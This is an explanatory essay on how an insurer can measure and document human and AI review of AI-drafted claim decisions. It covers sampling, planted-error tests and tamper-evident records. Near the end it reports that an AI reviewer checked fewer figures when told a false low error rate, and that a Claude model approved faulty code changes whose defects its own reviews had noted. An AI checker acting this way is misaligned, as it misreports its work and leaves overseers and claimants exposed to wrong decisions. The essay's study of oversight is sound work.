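An insurer with enough reviewers for only a third of its 10,000 monthly claims can't check them all properly, whatever the penalty. The insurer has to decide how much checking to pay for, and an inspector needs some way to tell whether that checking works.

### When output outgrows the people who check it

Software companies met this problem early because AI now writes much of their code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, each developer was proposing about twice as many code changes. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice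 as much to read.

| Share of code changes | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human reviewer approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load mostly by approving more changes without comment.

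The code did not obviously get worse. Developers sometimes reverse a change that causes trouble, and these reversals fell slightly as a share of all changes. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses many defects and that a large increase in new changes lowers it. A sceptic could still reasonably suspect that much of the lost human review had caught very little.

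That suspicion carries less weight for insurance, because faulty code often causes a failure that somebody notices, and a wrongful denial often does not.

Counting reviews can also hide a decline in their depth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the projects it examined, people kept reviewing about 80% of the changes written without AI but left roughly half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Longer changes might explain part of the fall.

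### What a check costs

Checking usually takes less time than doing the work, but it still takes a lot. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work and 404 minutes to do the task themselves. Even if the AI's work were instant and always right, a firm that reviewed all of it would save less than three quarters of the time.

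In medicine, editing AI drafts can take up all the time they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, and reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-writing tools, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. That time can be worthwhile, since the same review cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But if those clinicians had been in the room and remembered what the patient said, they had an advantage over a claims reviewer.

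A deployer can reduce the work of checking by having AI produce less output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that AI at a New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Staff had to look past the unneeded drafts.

It can also make the output easier to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services and asked how much a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the tool gave only answers, the person had to review everything, because nothing showed which were doubtful. When the tool had to cite its source and state its confidence, the person could skip about half. The error limit held in 17 of 20 tests. However, most of the documents were cleaner than real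 ones, and when the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for finding the wrong claims.

If the draft for the scan claim had to cite the page showing "no physiotherapy", it would at least direct the reviewer to the medical notes.

### What the insurer gets for its reviewers' hours

Suppose careful reviewers spend six minutes on each claim and catch 60% of the errors. That is slightly better than the 639 participants in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, who found an average of 54% of the 12 mistakes planted in AI-assisted writing. The insurer still has 200 wrong drafts a month, and 160 of them are among the 2,000 complicated claims.

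| What the reviewers do | Hours a month | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every draft for six minutes | 1,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Approve every draft in ten seconds, catching 5% of errors | 28 | 10 | 190 |
| Check 299 random drafts and miss nothing | 30 | About 6 | About 194 |
| Check only the complicated claims, for 18 minutes each | 600 | About 150 | About 50 |

The first two options produce identical files, with 10,000 signatures in each. The second and third take about the same time. Quick approval corrects a few more errors than the sample does, but only the sample shows the insurer how often its AI is wrong.

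The last option takes less time than a full check and misses fewer errors. This assumes that a reviewer finds 60% of the remaining errors in every six minutes, so one who spends 18 minutes misses 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The reviewer misses about ten errors in the complicated claims, and all 40 errors in the routine claims get through.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for where to draw the line. Checking pays only if the chance that a draft is wrong exceeds

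*κ / (c − R),*

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* is the cost of an error that escapes and *R* is the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. If six minutes finds 60% of errors, *κ* is about 6.5 minutes. If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, that equals 1,200 minutes of a reviewer's pay. Ignoring repairs, the threshold is about 0.55%. The routine claims, at 0.5%, fall just below it. For claims above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(error rate ÷ threshold), which comes to just under 18 minutes for complicated claims with an 8% error rate.

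In the model, if a better AI system halved the error rate on complicated claims to 4%, the insurer would cut its checks to 13 minutes and send out about 11 wrong decisions, the same number as before. Until the AI is good enough to go unchecked, improving it saves time without making the final decisions more accurate. To make them more accurate, the insurer has to find errors faster or pay more for the ones it misses.

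Using an average of $1,000 also obscures the claims where an error would do the most harm. If a wrongful denial could cause an injury worth $100,000, the threshold drops to about 0.0055%, and the insurer should check even routine claims of that kind. The formula is less helpful when spending more time on a check would not reveal the error, for example because the clinic never sent the letter.

### What a random sample can show

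If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size:

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).*

For an error rate of 1%, *n* is 299. If the insurer checks 299 random claims and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong, because if 1% or more were wrong, a sample of that size would be clean less than one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, *n* is 3 divided by *p*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean checks, or about 300 hours.

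A company with a million claims also needs to check 299, so large deployers need to sample only a small share of their output. A clinic that used AI for 300 letters a month would need to check about 190 of them to reach the same conclusion. It could instead pool its samples over a year, provided the AI and the type of letter stayed the same.

At the insurer's true error rate of 2%, the chance that the sample contains no errors is about one in 400, so checking the sample will almost certainly expose the problem.

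Whether sampling fixes the problem depends on what the insurer does after finding an error. If its software overlooks 18 physiotherapy letters a month, the sample has a 42% chance of including at least one of those claims, and three monthly samples have an 81% chance. If one such error led the insurer to recheck every denial that cited a lack of physiotherapy, it could correct all 18. Pullinger and Rowlands do not require surveyors who find an error in a dip sample to search for similar cases, but a duty on deployers could require them to do so and to record how many they found.

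The calculation assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of errors, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1.7%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% would take 498 clean checks, or about 50 hours. An insurer can't tell what a clean sample shows about the true error rate unless it knows what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### Planting mistakes to test the reviewers

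To measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, the insurer could take 50 correct drafts, put one mistake in each and mix them with the month's work. If the reviewers find 30, they are catching about 60%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 14 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 46% and 74%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted mistakes.

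Fifty is enough to tell careful reviewers from people who approve everything in ten seconds, who would find two or three. But it is too few for judging individuals. Split among six reviewers, it gives each about eight, and a person who finds four of eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The insurer should use a month's results to judge its process, and collect many months of results before judging a person.

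Planting mistakes in AI output can reveal weaknesses that a checker's qualifications would not suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. A hospital that recorded only the readers' names and years of experience would not have known how much wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy.

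Good planted mistakes are hard to write. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers, but the first set of errors was so obvious that the systems found nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder by deleting important text as well as inserting false statements. The insurer could do the same by removing a treatment from the AI's summary of the medical notes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) suggests two further precautions. It included an untouched copy of each paper to measure false alarms, and it spread subtle, clear and blatant errors thinly across several copies because few real papers contain a dozen mistakes.

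The answer key can be wrong too. Ahuja found that the key was wrong for one test case, so two models had lost marks for correct answers. At the insurer, a second clinician should confirm each planted mistake, and the software must stop the false denial from reaching a patient if the reviewer misses it.

Reviewing 50 planted errors would take five hours a month, and writing them perhaps 15 more. A manager could cheat by warning the reviewers, and reviewers might learn to recognise a fake policy number. Someone outside the claims department should therefore write and place the planted errors. Even then, these errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own, so 60% would be only an estimate of how well the reviewers do on real claims.

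### Making the record harder to fake

No single feature of a record can prove that a reviewer was careful. Each feature below addresses a different failure, and people can get round all of them.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Cost | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry for what the reviewer found and changed | Approving drafts unread | Up to a minute a claim | Make trivial edits, or have AI write the findings |
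| Automatic timing data | Reviews too fast to be real | Little money, but staff may feel watched | Leave the file open |
| Random selection by an outsider | Managers showing inspectors their best files | About 30 hours for 299 claims | Leave awkward claims off the list |
| Tamper-evident storage | Rewriting records after a complaint | Some software and administration | Write a false record in the first place |
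| More checking where stakes are higher | Spreading reviewers too thinly | Time to sort claims and audit the sorting | Label serious claims as minor |
| Protection for candid entries | Hiding doubts or a lack of time | Employers lose some freedom to discipline staff | Punish the reviewer for some other stated reason |

The first feature is probably most useful while the AI makes a fair number of mistakes. Each of the insurer's six reviewers handles about 1,670 drafts a month, of which 33 are wrong. A careful reviewer would correct about 20 of those, and someone who approved drafts unread would correct about two, so counting corrections would be enough to tell them apart. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the careful reviewer would correct two and the careless one probably none. That difference is too small to prove much, so planted mistakes become more important as AI improves.

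The insurer should count only the changes that affect what a claimant receives. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that doctors' average rate of changing words in AI-drafted notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A high rate might mean that a doctor checks carefully, or only that they strongly dislike how the software writes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. That record would also show when a reviewer switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one.

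Timing data creates the greatest risk of excessive surveillance. Software that recorded every keystroke could capture private messages, and managers might use it to penalise people for thinking before typing or to make them work faster. A regulator can learn a lot without individual logs. If two full-time reviewers have 333 paid hours between them for 10,000 claims, they have an average of two minutes for each. The law could let inspectors see individual timings for the claims in their sample but stop managers from using those timings to rank staff by speed.

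An outsider's random selection works only if the list of claims is complete. The regulator could compare the number of claims on the list with the number of decision letters the insurer sent, then choose the claims and collect the files the same day. To guard against later rewriting, the insurer's software could compute a short code, called a hash, from each day's records and send it to the regulator. Changing one word in a record would change that day's code.

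Setting the thresholds in advance helps distinguish sensible choices about what to check from laziness. In the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified an average of about 70% of what AI drafted for them. The survey could not show whether they were skipping the safe parts or trusting the tool too much. A written rule about which claims receive a full check would let an inspector tell which, provided reviewers also sampled the claims labelled as minor.

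Protection for candid entries should cover the reviewer, not the insurer. A reviewer who writes "no time to read the specialist's letter" should not lose pay for admitting it, but the patient should still be able to use the note in an appeal. Some reviewers might then add the phrase to every claim as an excuse, but the insurer's staffing figures would show whether it had allowed them enough time.

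### When a check by a second AI system should count

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI already reviewed more of the code than people did. Ignoring AI checks would be odd if they find errors that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of papers remarked that the AI had found problems in code that human reviewers would not normally open.

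In Litvak's results, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they often missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Newer models may do better, but a treatment missing from a summary matters to the patient who needs the scan.

A reviewer's false alarms matter as much as the defects it catches. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on planted defects and on 69 sound changes. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.

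Suppose a second system flags 90% of the insurer's wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would receive 670 claims and, at 18 minutes each, would need about 200 hours. They would correct about 168 errors and leave 32, which is better than any option in the earlier table. If the system wrongly flagged 58% of correct drafts, the highest rate in the astrophysics test, reviewing every flagged claim at the same pace would take nearly 1,760 hours. Software developers also have to check AI flags that may be wrong, though on a smaller scale. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they checked whether the AI's review comments were valid.

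The second system may also miss the same errors as the first. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found every textbook bug, but when the bugs depended on specialist knowledge missing from the code, detection by AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%. An AI system that was not given the insurance policy cannot check output against its requirement of six weeks of physiotherapy. Asking the same system to check its own output is not a reliable remedy. Ahuja found that a second pass took 2.3 times as long as producing a plain answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

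The instructions given to a checking system affect how thoroughly it checks. Lijo gave an AI reviewer briefs containing nine figures each and told it that the error rate of the system that wrote them was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. A deployer should therefore keep the checking system's instructions along with its results.

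The insurer also has to decide what happens when the system finds a problem. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) describes a Claude model that accepted 28 faulty code changes, although its own reviews had identified the defect in 16 of them. If the insurer's software acted only on the final verdict, it would send out a denial even if the log already showed why the denial was wrong.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for checking the drafts that the second system does not flag. A person checks every decision where the system's confidence falls below a threshold, and a random sample of the rest. Errors in the random checks raise the threshold, so that people check more. If the insurer spot-checks one in 20 of the confident drafts, each error it finds there counts as 20, because about 19 other errors probably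 went unchecked. Over time, the method keeps the share of errors that nobody checks close to a chosen limit, even if the confidence scores are poor.

The guarantee assumes that human reviewers are always right. With a limit of 10%, they would check the drafts containing 90% of the errors. If they caught 60% of those errors, 46% of all errors would still get through. Automated selection therefore makes it more important to test the reviewers.

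An automated check should count towards a deployer's duty if the deployer has tested it on the kinds of documents it will check, including drafts with planted errors and drafts with none, and repeats the test whenever the software changes. A person should have to resolve each problem the software flags, and the record should state which checks were made by software. Even a very good system could not replace the reviewer where the law requires a person's judgement, as Arizona's does for medical denials. For those denials, the system could only help the medical director decide where to look first.
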